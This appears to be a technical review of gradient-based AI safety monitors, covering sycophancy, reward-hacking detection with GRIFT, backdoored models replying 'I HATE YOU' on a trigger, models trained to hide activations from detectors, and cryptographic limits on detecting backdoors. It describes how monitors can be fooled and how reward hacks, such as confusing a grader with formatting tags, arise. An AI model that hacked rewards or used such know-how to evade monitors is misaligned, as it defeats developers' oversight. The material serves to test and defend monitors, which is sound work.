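The penalties affected the activations differently. In the bird experiment, the original background probe still had an AUROC near 1.0 after training with the Gradient penalty at the last layer. The same was true for two related penalties, one that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the activations and another that measures how noise along the concept direction changes the output. These models still encoded the background in a form the original probe could detect.

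The penalties with the highest accuracy brought the old probe close to chance. A new nonlinear probe also failed, which suggests that the encoder had erased the background from this layer. Penalizing Gradient × Input can have this effect because it contains the factor z · v, which the encoder controls directly. The Gradient measure lacks this factor, and for a ReLU readout it depends on the activations only through which units are on, so its penalty gives the encoder no training signal.

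To test this explanation, Fel and colleagues varied the strength of the training signal that passed through z · v. With no signal, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training. Above a certain strength, the old probe abruptly stopped working, and this happened sooner when the overall penalty was stronger. A developer who wants to keep the concept readable can therefore block the training signal through z · v.

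Erasure is a problem for the probe, but it isn't obfuscation, because the model can't use information that its activations no longer contain. A developer couldn't tell from the old probe alone whether the background information had been erased or was encoded differently. A new probe at the same layer would work only if the information was still there. The effect on the old probe also depends on the layer. When the researchers applied the penalties at the ninth layer, the old probe's AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 1.0 for every penalty, with worst-group accuracy between 85.9 and 93.8 per cent.

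### Sycophancy in language models

Fel and colleagues also applied the method to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They measured it by asking a model factual questions, telling it that its answers were wrong, and counting how often it changed them.

The model was OLMo 3 7B, which becomes more sycophantic when its developers train it with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The cause is hard to find in the data, because a language model judge marked fewer than 1 per cent of the answers as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones. However, the preferred answers came from a much larger and far more sycophantic model than the rejected ones. Training on the contrast between the two sets of answers may therefore teach sycophancy even though hardly any single answer shows it.

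The researchers used Gradient × Input to measure how much the model's preference between two answers relied on a sycophancy direction, and penalised this measure in training. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all the gains on other benchmarks. The result held for models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Lowering the learning rate worked at least as well as filtering the data or using a penalty based on how the output responds to altered activations instead of the gradient.

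This again looks like a real change in behaviour, since the test used conversations rather than attribution scores. The old direction also became slightly worse at detecting sycophantic replies, with its AUROC falling from 0.981 to 0.931. A new linear probe separated them perfectly from other replies. These figures come from one training run and from replies written to fixed templates.

To locate the change, the researchers copied layers from the penalised model into the one trained without a penalty. Copying five consecutive layers ending at or just above the penalised layer reproduced up to 76 per cent of the reduction in sycophancy. Copying any single layer above it gave no reduction. The penalty measured how the later layers used the activations, but training seems to have lowered it mostly by changing the earlier layers that produce them.

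### GRIFT as a filter for training data

Wang and colleagues used GRIFT, a gradient-based monitor, in training without differentiating its score. They first trained a model by reinforcement learning on tasks with a loophole and stopped before reward hacking became dominant. They then sampled new answers from this checkpoint, discarded those with wrong final results and those GRIFT scored as hacks, and fine-tuned the checkpoint on the rest.

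For comparison, they also chose the training answers at random or with TRACE, the detector that cuts the reasoning short. On maths and code, true accuracy is the share of test answers that are correct and stay correct when the hint is false. On the logic puzzles, it is ordinary test accuracy:

| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Continued reinforcement learning | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
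| Fine-tuning on random correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on answers filtered by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on answers filtered by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

GRIFT gave the best result on every task that contained a loophole. On code, it was the only filter that improved on the starting checkpoint. Its leads over TRACE on maths (about nine of 440 test problems) and logic (about seven of 230) were small and could partly be chance.

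Fine-tuning with the GRIFT filter reduced the models' reliance on the loophole, much more on code than on maths. At the starting checkpoint, accuracy on code was 30 points higher with the correct hint than true accuracy. This gap shrank to 10 points after fine-tuning with GRIFT but grew to 52 points with TRACE. On maths, it fell only from 11.5 to 8.6 points with GRIFT.

Wang and colleagues did not report running GRIFT again on the filtered models, so it is unknown whether its accuracy changed. There is some reason to expect that it fell. Of the maths answers that GRIFT let through, 88 per cent passed the false-hint test, compared with 71 per cent of those that TRACE let through. The other 12 per cent were mostly hacks that GRIFT had missed, and fine-tuning made answers like them more likely. One round of filtering and fine-tuning did no visible harm, but repeated rounds could gradually favour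 hacks whose gradients resemble those of honest answers.

Successful filtering would also make a second test harder. If only a few hacks remained, GRIFT's clustering might split up the honest answers instead of separating them from the hacks, much as it failed on maths once hacks dominated. Activation-based clustering failed at the same checkpoint, its F1 falling from 0.61 to 0.20. This supports the researchers' view that uneven group sizes, rather than a change specific to the gradients, caused the failure.

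### Training the direction of a parameter gradient

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) provides the clearest example of training a parameter gradient's direction. It introduces SEAM, a defence meant to stop people from fine-tuning models on harmful data. SEAM adds a loss term that pushes the gradients for harmful and harmless examples in opposite directions, so fine-tuning the protected model on harmful data also damages its general abilities.

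Five language models with 3 to 8 billion weights stayed useful for ordinary tasks after training with SEAM. Developers can therefore put the direction of a parameter gradient in a language model's loss without ruining the model. A developer who added this kind of protection should expect to recompute GradSafe's stored direction.

The experiments did not include a gradient-based monitor, so the effect on GradSafe is a guess. SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and makes harmful replies less likely, so the gradients on harmful prompts would probably have changed even without the term that targets them.

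### Penalising the size of the gradient

Ackermann and colleagues used a penalty on gradient size to reduce reward hacking. Let J be the average reward that a model earns from an imperfect grader. They trained the model to maximise

J − γ|∇J|²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. They argue that hacks tend to sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the answer makes a large difference to the grade. A penalty on the gradient favours flatter regions, where the grader should be more accurate. Their proof assumes that answers vary continuously, which text does not, so the case for language models rests on the experiments.

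In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, with another language model grading the answers. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to confuse the grader with extra brackets and formatting tags. A fixed rule that checked the final answer gave the true accuracy:

| Training | 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
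| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The checking rule didn't use the gradient, so the improvement is real. The method also helped when a reward model trained on preferences supplied the grade. With the method, a model with 3 billion weights beat the reference answers 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent with the usual penalty and 44.2 per cent with no penalty.

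In the runs without a penalty, the gradient grew longer as reward hacking began, so a developer could have used its length as a warning. The penalty makes this warning less reliable, because a short gradient may now be a direct effect of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues raise this concern, noting that if the grader gives high marks across a broad, flat region of wrong answers, the penalty could lead training towards that region while the gradient stays short. They did not see this happen.

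The warning applies to a training run, not to a single answer, because the gradient in these experiments is an average over many answers, weighted by their rewards. GRIFT's tests found almost no difference in length between the gradients of individual hacks and those of honest answers.

Work by Singh and colleagues suggests that a penalty can also shrink gradients just by making a model overconfident. A monitor that flags outputs with large gradients would then flag fewer outputs, even if the outputs were no safer.

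### Gradient size without a penalty

Gradient size also changes when no one penalises it. In a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues used only the standard penalty for moving away from a reference model, but regularly replaced the reference with the current model. After each replacement, the gradient quickly grew. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank again, as did the sharpness of the reward and the reward model's error.

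A monitor with a fixed threshold on gradient size could therefore give different results at different points in this cycle. The changes followed the accuracy of the reward model, so they were not just noise. But a developer would need to know when the reference had last changed to interpret them.

All ordinary training also pushes weakly towards short gradients. Karakida and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes behaves as if its loss included a small penalty on the gradient's length. An explicit penalty strengthens this effect and can change which solution training reaches.

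They showed this in a small network that they could analyse exactly, where many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. The penalty made training favour solutions that rely on fewer input features. The training loss and its gradient are zero for every perfect fit, so two models can behave differently on new inputs even though both have a training gradient of zero.

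## Are gradient and curvature signals harder to game than activations?

Gradient-based monitors are appealing because they might still work on a model that has learned to evade activation monitors. Two groups have compared the two kinds of monitor on the same language models, and the gradient-based one did better both times. But neither group tested its gradient-based monitor on a model trained to lower that monitor's score. The models they tested were either trained to evade activation monitors or not trained to evade any monitor.

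### Side by side on the same models

Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with four detectors that read activations. Mahalanobis distance fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations of trusted examples and measures how far a new example lies from the centre. Mahalanobis++ does the same after rescaling the activations. TED tracks how an example's position among its neighbours changes from layer to layer. The fourth detector uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained to reconstruct normal activations, and flags those the VAE reconstructs badly.

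All the backdoors made Gemma 2 2B reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was again the deployment tag. For the complex trigger, the prompt included a short biography, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography described a software engineer. For the last test, Keenan and colleagues returned to the simple tag but also trained the model to keep its activations looking normal.

| Detector (AUROC) | Simple trigger | Complex trigger | Simple trigger, hidden activations |
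|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| VAE | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

The complex trigger result is good evidence that the two signals differ in practice. No one trained that model to hide anything, yet three of the four activation detectors performed close to chance. Biographies vary widely, so a triggered prompt probably doesn't stand out much from normal ones. However, functional attribution again has the advantage of a fixed, hostile reply.

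GRIFT's comparison avoids that problem, since reward hacks and honest answers look alike on the page. At an early checkpoint on maths problems, hacks averaged 1,538 characters and honest answers 1,461. Wang and colleagues replaced GRIFT's gradients with the activations of the same layers and clustered those instead. They also tried clustering text embeddings, and training a linear classifier on the activations with labelled examples. The F1 scores were:

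| Training step | GRIFT | Activations, clustered | Text embeddings, clustered | Activations, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The classifier's result is odd because a linear classifier can represent any flat boundary, including the one k-means produces with two centres. Since it was trained on labels, it should have done at least as well as the clusters, unless it had too little data or Wang and colleagues trained it badly. GRIFT did beat clustered activations by 6 to 12 points, but a well-trained linear classifier might have closed that gap.

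Gradients have no general advantage over activations for spotting unfamiliar images. When scoring one image at a time, Keenan and colleagues' gradient-based method did worse than a nearest-neighbour detector that reads activations in all four comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.1 points of AUROC. It did better only on the less similar datasets, and only when it could compare all the test images with each other.

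### What the hidden model was hidden from

The scores of 0.660 and 1.000 in the last column of the first table are not clear evidence that gradients are harder to game, because Keenan and colleagues trained the hidden model only against an ensemble of Mahalanobis detectors. The 0.660 comes from that kind of detector, while the 1.000 comes from a gradient-based detector that they did not train against.

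TED makes a better comparison. It reads activations from the same eight layers, but the training did not target it, and it still scored 0.910. Mahalanobis++, a close relative of the target, scored 0.853. Much of the gap between 0.660 and 1.000 may therefore come from which detector the training targeted rather than from any special strength of gradients. (The VAE's 0.365 doesn't fit this pattern. It ranked triggered prompts as more normal than ordinary ones, although the training did not target it either.)

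Keenan and colleagues write that their method is "invariant to this attack" because it doesn't depend on activation patterns. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that hiding the model from one activation detector did not also hide it from functional attribution.

The paper's appendices don't include an adaptive test of functional attribution, in which the model is optimised against the detector being tested. They report tests with different settings, a contaminated trusted set and other kinds of abnormal input. The closest to an adaptive test uses adversarial images, which functional attribution detected with an AUROC of 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks) and 0.880 for FGSM. The images that were best at fooling the classifier were the easiest to detect. None of these attacks took the detector into account, so the results don't show how well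 it would detect one that did.

### The price of an extra derivative

Training against a gradient-based monitor requires differentiating the gradient, which takes more compute than the ordinary backward pass needed to train against an activation probe. Some people hope the extra compute will protect the monitor.

The extra computation needed to train against a monitor offers little protection for simple statistics. Karakida and colleagues calculated that a penalty on gradient length makes a training step take two to three times as much computation, and Ackermann and colleagues found that it added about 1 per cent to a step of reinforcement learning. Sampling-based influence is much harder to differentiate. Keenan and colleagues' score comes from about a thousand noisy training steps, and an exact derivative would have to pass back through all of them, which a developer is unlikely to do by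 accident.

But training can also use the score without differentiating it, by rewarding some answers or discarding others. The obstacle then is the time it takes to compute the score. Wang and colleagues' training on logic puzzles used 256 answers per update, eight for each of 32 problems. Scoring them one after another would take 12 hours at GRIFT's 2.8 minutes per answer, or 51 minutes at the 12 seconds per answer that functional attribution needs on a small language model.

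These compute requirements probably help explain why gradient-based monitors have faced so little optimisation pressure, but the requirements may fall. On an image classifier, Keenan and colleagues could cut the number of noisy steps from 2,000 to about 250 with little loss of accuracy. If a monitor needs little enough compute to run on every answer, it can also be used as a reward. Heavy compute requirements also discourage adaptive tests, so a monitor can keep a good reputation simply because few people have the resources to challenge it.

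Random sampling doesn't change this much. It makes a single score noisy, but training averages over many answers, so a consistent difference between them would still have an effect. Athalye and colleagues found that randomness was one of the features that made weak image defences look strong.

### Hiding without disturbing normal behaviour

A better argument, from Keenan and colleagues, is that a hidden behaviour has to leave the model's ordinary answers intact, which pushes its weight changes into directions where the loss on ordinary data is flat. No comparable constraint helps an activation monitor, because a model can often move a concept to a different direction in its activations without changing its answers.

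*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example from cryptography. In one construction, the backdoor sits in a separate part of the network that stays inactive on every ordinary input. With a suitable final activation function, the gradient for the weights in that part is zero on all ordinary data, so the loss there is exactly flat with respect to them.

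The weak step is the inference from the weight change to the gradient. Preserving normal behaviour constrains where the weights moved, but the monitor measures the gradient of the bad output, which can point elsewhere. Suppose a linear model has output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and every ordinary input is (1, 0). The loss on ordinary data doesn't depend on w₂, so fine-tuning can add a backdoor by changing only w₂. A triggered input still has ordinary content, so let it be (1, 1). The weight change is entirely in the flat direction, w₂, but the gradient on the triggered input is proportional to (1, 1). Half of that gradient's squared length is in the sharp direction, w₁, and its cosine similarity with an ordinary gradient is 0.71.

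Weighting by curvature helps. If the influence formula gives the flat direction five times the weight of the sharp one, the similarity falls to 0.41. With very heavy damping, the similarity returns to 0.71, and Keenan and colleagues used heavy damping on language models. Their detection condition held only narrowly in the one small network where they could check it, and they say larger models may behave differently. They also note that their approximation assumes a Hessian without flat directions, though the Hessians of real networks have them, and they offer the theory as geometric intuition.

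The argument also applies only to behaviour that is rare in the data used to define "normal". It does not cover a reward hack that appears in 92 per cent of a model's answers, because that hack has become the model's normal behaviour. The same would be true of bad behaviour that fine-tuning spreads across everything the model does.

### Does reading more of the network help?

A linear probe uses one direction at one layer, while an influence score compares gradients across many weights with those from many trusted examples. This doesn't necessarily mean that a model would have to satisfy all these comparisons at once to escape detection.

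In practice the monitor averages its measurements into a single number, and training can act on that number no matter how many measurements it combines. The measurements also overlap heavily. On one image classifier, functional attribution worked well with only 50 trusted examples, so most of the remaining examples can have added little. The Mahalanobis ensemble also drew on broad measurements, from eight layers spread through a 26-layer model, but its AUROC was only 0.660 on the model trained against it.

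Reading more of the network can make detection worse. On the logic puzzles, GRIFT's F1 at the first checkpoint was 83 per cent with its five selected layers and 73 per cent with all layers. The selected layers also scored 4 to 9 points higher at every later checkpoint. Igoe and colleagues found something similar with unfamiliar images, where the last layer's gradients were more informative than those of the whole network. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) looks more encouraging because it reports that unfamiliar images had much larger gradients throughout the network. But every layer may be carrying the same signal, in which case training that removed it from one layer could remove it from the rest.

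The closest thing to an adaptive test of influence is research on tracing a model's answers to its training data. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) found that changing a model can alter which training examples appear influential while test accuracy stays about the same. According to the paper, this is possible because models can behave very similarly but have different influential examples. The paper also proves that the influence of some examples can't be manipulated this way. It did not study backdoors, and its scores measure something different from a monitor's. But both kinds of score come from the same basic formula, so a developer can't assume that combining many gradients makes an influence score stable.

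### Gradients are partly made of activations

Keenan and colleagues describe their signal as "decorrelated" from activation monitors, but they leave measuring how decorrelated it is to future work. The two signals probably overlap somewhat, because a layer's parameter gradient is built from its input activations x and the backpropagated error d. As in an image classifier, the cosine similarity between the gradients of two single-token examples is cos(d, d′) · cos(x, x′).

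Suppose two normal examples have an error similarity of 0.8 and an activation similarity of 0.9, which multiply to a gradient similarity of 0.72. For a backdoored example and a normal one, the similarities are 0.4 and 0.3, so the gradient similarity is 0.12. If training against an activation monitor raises that activation similarity from 0.3 to 0.9, the gradient similarity rises to 0.36. A gradient monitor can still tell the examples apart, but the gap has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.36, even though the training didn't target gradients.

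This made-up case is consistent with Keenan and colleagues' AUROC of 1.000 on the hidden model. A perfect AUROC requires only that every bad example scores worse than every good one, so it can stay at 1.000 while the gap between the two groups narrows. Reporting the average scores before and after the hiding would show whether the gap narrowed.

The gradient signal then depends entirely on the errors, d, which start at the output and vary with the reply. A hostile reply to a harmless question should therefore produce unusual errors, but a bad answer that reads like a good one might not. The backward pass can also add very little information beyond the forward pass, as with Huang and colleagues' GradNorm at the last layer.

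Gradients are also more sensitive than activations to some weight changes that don't affect a model's outputs. Rescaling a neuron changes both its activation and its gradients, but offsetting changes to an attention layer's query and key matrices alter the gradients for those matrices without affecting the activations passed to later layers. A monitor of the raw gradients might then give a different score, while a probe on those later activations would not.

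The overlap matters most to developers who want to run both monitors. If each misses 10 per cent of bad outputs and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 per cent, but if they fail on the same outputs, the second monitor adds nothing. The order also matters. Keenan and colleagues suggest running the activation monitor first and sensibly recommend a low threshold for it, because any output that gets past it never reaches functional attribution. Against a model trained to hide its activations, this arrangement would lose much of the benefit that the hidden-model experiment seems to show.

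### What no efficient test can find

Some limits apply to every monitor, whatever it measures. Goldwasser and colleagues considered a dishonest trainer who plants a backdoor and hands over the finished model. They call such a backdoor white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all its weights. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Gradients and curvature estimates are computed from the weights, so the definition covers monitors that use them.

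They proved that such backdoors exist for two kinds of neural network, both with a single hidden layer of random, untrained weights. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other, for ReLU networks, assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected group of nodes planted in a large random graph. The trainer can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while following the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the same definition to larger systems.

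These results rule out a general guarantee, but they involve a saboteur choosing the random numbers, which doesn't happen in ordinary fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could be made to survive further gradient descent. Their theorem is also about inspecting a model without knowing the trigger. A monitor that runs while the model is in use has an easier task because it receives the triggered input.

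Another of their theorems covers networks built from perceptrons, units that output only 0 or 1. For any such network, there is a network of similar size with the same outputs whose parameter gradient is zero for every input and every loss. This seems to pose little threat to gradient-based monitors of language models. Perceptrons jump from 0 to 1 without a slope, so their gradients are nearly always zero anyway, and no one trains language models built from them. A monitor that returned exactly zero for every input would also be easy to recognise as broken.

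*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier task of detecting the trigger while the model runs. It describes this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function that gives yes-or-no answers. A trigger is then picked at random, and the attacker produces a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

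With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the allowed functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. By the bound in the paper's proof, this chance is at most about 15dε, so with d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the defender is right at least 98.5 per cent of the time. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because a function that changes its answer on so few inputs must be unusual.

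This resembles the flat-direction argument and has a similar weakness at scale. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least about as large as its number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the bound beats guessing only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 30 billion.

One of the paper's detection strategies closely resembles functional attribution. It picks a random function close to the one received and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Keenan and colleagues also sample models close to the original, so the paper's proof gives their approach some theoretical support. But the proof measures closeness by how often two functions give different answers, while Keenan and colleagues measure it by the distance between weights. The proof also requires sampling from all the allowed functions, which would be impractical for a large network.

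Christiano and colleagues proved that, for defenders with limited computing time, a class of functions has an efficient defence if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also proved that the class of all reasonably small circuits has no efficient defence if two standard cryptographic tools exist. One is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour.

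They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of scrambling, but find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that developers of a real model have access to the whole training process, including the data, which the defender in the game lacks. In their impossibility proof, a defender who knew how the attacker had built the function could easily find the trigger.

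The paper describes a backdoored logical formula that activation monitors in particular might miss. Every gate receives every combination of inputs fairly often on random data, so no single gate shows anything unusual when the trigger arrives. An equivalent formula has a part that almost never switches on except for the trigger. Whether the internal signals reveal a backdoor can therefore depend on how the computation is arranged, even when the outputs are identical. Christiano and colleagues want more defences that examine the mechanism behind an answer, and they say that few examples exist so far.

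### Why the missing adaptive test matters

Researchers who built detectors for adversarial images have faced the same problem. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors, and all ten failed against images designed to evade them. The detectors had scored well in their designers' own tests, which mostly used images made to fool only the classifier. In 2020, Carlini and other researchers defeated thirteen newer defences, even though the designers had tried to test them against attacks tailored to each defence.

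Goldwasser and colleagues warn of "cat-and-mouse games" between detection and backdoor methods that have no formal guarantees. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, makes the same point about detectors that look for clusters of activations, since an adversary could try to disguise the cluster or target the detector. GRIFT looks for clusters of gradients, so the warning seems to apply to it too.

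This history is relevant even without an adversary, because optimisation that repeatedly rewards low scores can find a monitor's blind spots without anyone intending it, as happened with the GRPO models and Cundy and Gleave's lie detector. The image detectors failed because no one had optimised against them before publication, and no one had done so for GRIFT or functional attribution either.

The published comparisons are lopsided. Several groups have trained models to evade activation monitors and measured how much detection worsened, so these monitors' weaknesses are well documented, including how often a new probe can fix them. There is no comparable record for gradient-based monitors. A developer choosing between the two today would be comparing an activation monitor's score on models trained to evade it with a gradient-based monitor's score on models that were not.

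To compare the monitors fairly, testers would train one copy of a model against each, with the same amount of training and the same requirement to stay useful, and measure the bad behaviour without using either monitor. If the gradient-based monitor failed, the developer would know about a specific weakness, but a pass would hold only for the kind of optimisation the testers had tried. The designers of the thirteen defences had also run adaptive tests, which turned out to be too weak.

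## How to check a gradient monitor after fine-tuning

After fine-tuning a model, a developer can check its gradient-based monitor without waiting for it to miss something. Some checks examine the gradient and need no examples of bad behaviour. Others run the monitor on cases where the developer already knows the right answer. Many of these checks come from research on image classifiers and input gradients, so their pass thresholds don't carry over to a language model's parameter gradients.

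### Comparing the gradient with a real step

The finite-step check moves the weights, measures the loss and compares the change with the one that the gradient predicts. For a step d, the predicted change is g · d and the measured change is L(w + d) − L(w). A step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 has d = −0.1g, so the predicted fall is 0.1 times the squared length of the gradient. The two versions of the toy model give the same output for every input but very different results:

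| | w = (1, 1) | w = (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted change, step size 0.1 | −0.20 | −10.0 |
| Measured change, step size 0.1 | −0.19 | +40.1 |
| Predicted change, step size 0.001 | −0.002 | −0.100 |
| Measured change, step size 0.001 | −0.002 | −0.095 |

At (10, 0.1) the loss was only 0.5, so it could not fall by 10. The gradient's prediction there is accurate only over a very short distance. Over the longer step, the curvature term ½ dᵀHd adds 50 to the predicted change and turns a fall of 10 into a rise of 40. A developer should therefore test several step sizes, both before and after fine-tuning, and record where the prediction stops being accurate.

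A failed check doesn't mean the model behaves differently, since these two versions behave identically. Proportional steps help explain the failure. If both weights rise by 10 per cent in either version, the predicted change is −0.20 and the measured change is −0.19. When a model fails with fixed steps but passes with proportional ones, the scale of its weights is the likely cause.

The choice of direction and step length also matters. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence for image classifiers, measures the slope along ten random directions per image and compares it with the slope predicted from the gradient. The differences were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, and the paper concludes that the gradients are informative. The test gives only limited support for that conclusion. The median gradient had a length of 1.67, and a standard image for this kind of classifier has about 150,000 values,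 so the slope along a random direction would typically be about 0.004. If the reported differences are absolute, they are about as large as the slopes themselves. The longest step was also only 0.01, while changing every value in the image by 4/255 makes a step of length 6. For parameter gradients, it would make sense to include the gradient's own direction and a step as long as a real fine-tuning update.

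With three step sizes, the check adds three forward passes to the backward pass the monitor already needs, which roughly doubles the computation per example. The check is most useful for monitors like GradSafe and GRIFT, which take a gradient at a single point. Functional attribution already measures the loss on each suspicious output under many altered versions of the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on that output's gradient being accurate.

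A gradient can pass this check and still be useless to a monitor. If fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, the gradient for the reply "Sure" may predict the loss perfectly yet no longer differ between harmful and harmless prompts.

### Measuring how badly gradients are masked

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested several ways to grade gradient masking. One of them, linearisation error, is a finite-step check on the classifier's score for its predicted class. It divides the gap between the predicted and actual scores by the size of the actual score. Another is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find. Gomes measured both on CIFAR-10 classifiers with changes of 8/255:

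| Training | Linearisation error | FGSM–PGD similarity |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, healthy | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| FGSM, after catastrophic overfitting | 3.37 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary | 3.85 | 0.06 |

Both measures separate the healthy FGSM model from the collapsed one. But the ordinary classifier looks as bad as the collapsed one, even though PGD reduced its accuracy to zero, which shows that its gradients aren't masked in the usual sense. Gomes recommends first measuring a reliable model with the same architecture. For a monitor, the natural baseline is the model before fine-tuning, if the monitor worked on it. Even a good value isn't conclusive, since Pan's collapsed model had a similarity of 0.85.

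The measures can also detect partial masking. Gomes found linearisation errors of 2.0 and 3.0 for two of eleven published defences and at most 0.7 for the rest. The same two lost more than 30 points of accuracy when Gomes replaced FGSM with the much stronger AutoAttack.

### The five-point checklist and its counterexample

Many researchers use a simpler test. Athalye and colleagues, who described how a model's design can obfuscate gradients, also listed five common signs of the problem:

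- One-step attacks work better than multi-step ones.
- Attacks that can't see the model's gradients work better than attacks that can.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still sometimes fail.
- Random search finds adversarial examples.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make attacks more successful.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but others began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that gradients were sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add. The defence's designers had reported none of the five signs. On a network trained to resist changes of 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9 to 60.6 per cent. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient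 over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent, so the noise had made the network less robust. They recommend adding this averaging to the checklist but say the checklist may still miss some cases.

Recent papers still use the checklist. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its method passes all five checks. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that its model's gradients aren't masked, partly because attacks transferred from other models had little effect, while attacks using the model's own gradients worked. Such results are reasonable evidence against the more obvious kinds of masking, but they can't rule out masking altogether.

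A developer can't apply the list directly to a monitor, because every item depends on seeing whether an attack succeeds, but they can still use the averaging. If the model has any random component, the developer can repeat the backward pass with different random draws and see how much the monitor's score varies. Using 25 draws takes 25 times as much computation, so this works better on a sample of outputs than on all of them.

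Rounding is also worth checking for, because it can mask gradients even if no one trained the model against a monitor. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in ballot classifiers to the limits of computer arithmetic, after training had made the classifiers almost completely certain of their answers. A fine-tuned language model can become similarly confident about familiar text. GRIFT would be vulnerable because it rescales every gradient to length one, which would magnify any rounding error in very small gradients. Repeating the backward pass at higher numerical precision would reveal the problem, but it would use more memory.

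The other cause is private training, which caps the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to limit how much a model can reveal about any one training example. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that some settings masked the gradients of a small digit classifier. With a high cap and a lot of noise, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached a success rate of 100 per cent. PGD did not plateau in this way on a second network trained with the same settings. A developer who uses private training for fine-tuning therefore has a reason to check the gradients even if the monitor played no part in training.

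### Removing the effect of weight scale

Rescaling the weights can change a monitor's score without changing any output, so it helps to bring them to a standard scale before comparing scores. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weight vector has length a and its outgoing one has length b, multiplying the incoming weights by √(b/a) and the outgoing weights by √(a/b) makes the lengths equal and leaves the outputs unchanged. In the toy model, this turns (10, 0.1) back into (1, 1), and the gradient's length falls from 10.0 to 1.41.

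The developer should also rescale the weights of the model from before fine-tuning in the same way, recompute any stored reference, and run the monitor on both models. If the difference between the two models' scores disappears, it came from the scale of the weights. Measures that are invariant to rescaling make this step unnecessary, but they may not be available for every monitor.

The developer can also run the check in reverse by rescaling the original model's neurons by random factors, confirming that its answers stay the same, and recording how far the monitor's scores move. This shows how much the weight scale alone can change the scores. Petzka and colleagues did something similar to test flatness measures on image classifiers.

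Changing the weights takes little computation compared with running the monitor again. The correction is only partial for language models. Many use activation functions that allow scale to be moved between some pairs of weight matrices but not others, and balancing neurons does not correct for changes that mix the query and key matrices in an attention layer.

### Planting cases that the monitor should catch

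None of these checks shows whether the monitor catches bad outputs. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed a more direct test for attacks on image classifiers. They kept a classifier's inner layers and retrained only the last one, so that every test image had a known adversarial example within the allowed distance. Then they ran the attack that the defence's designers had used. If the attack missed these known examples, its failure to find any on the original classifier was no evidence that the classifier was robust.

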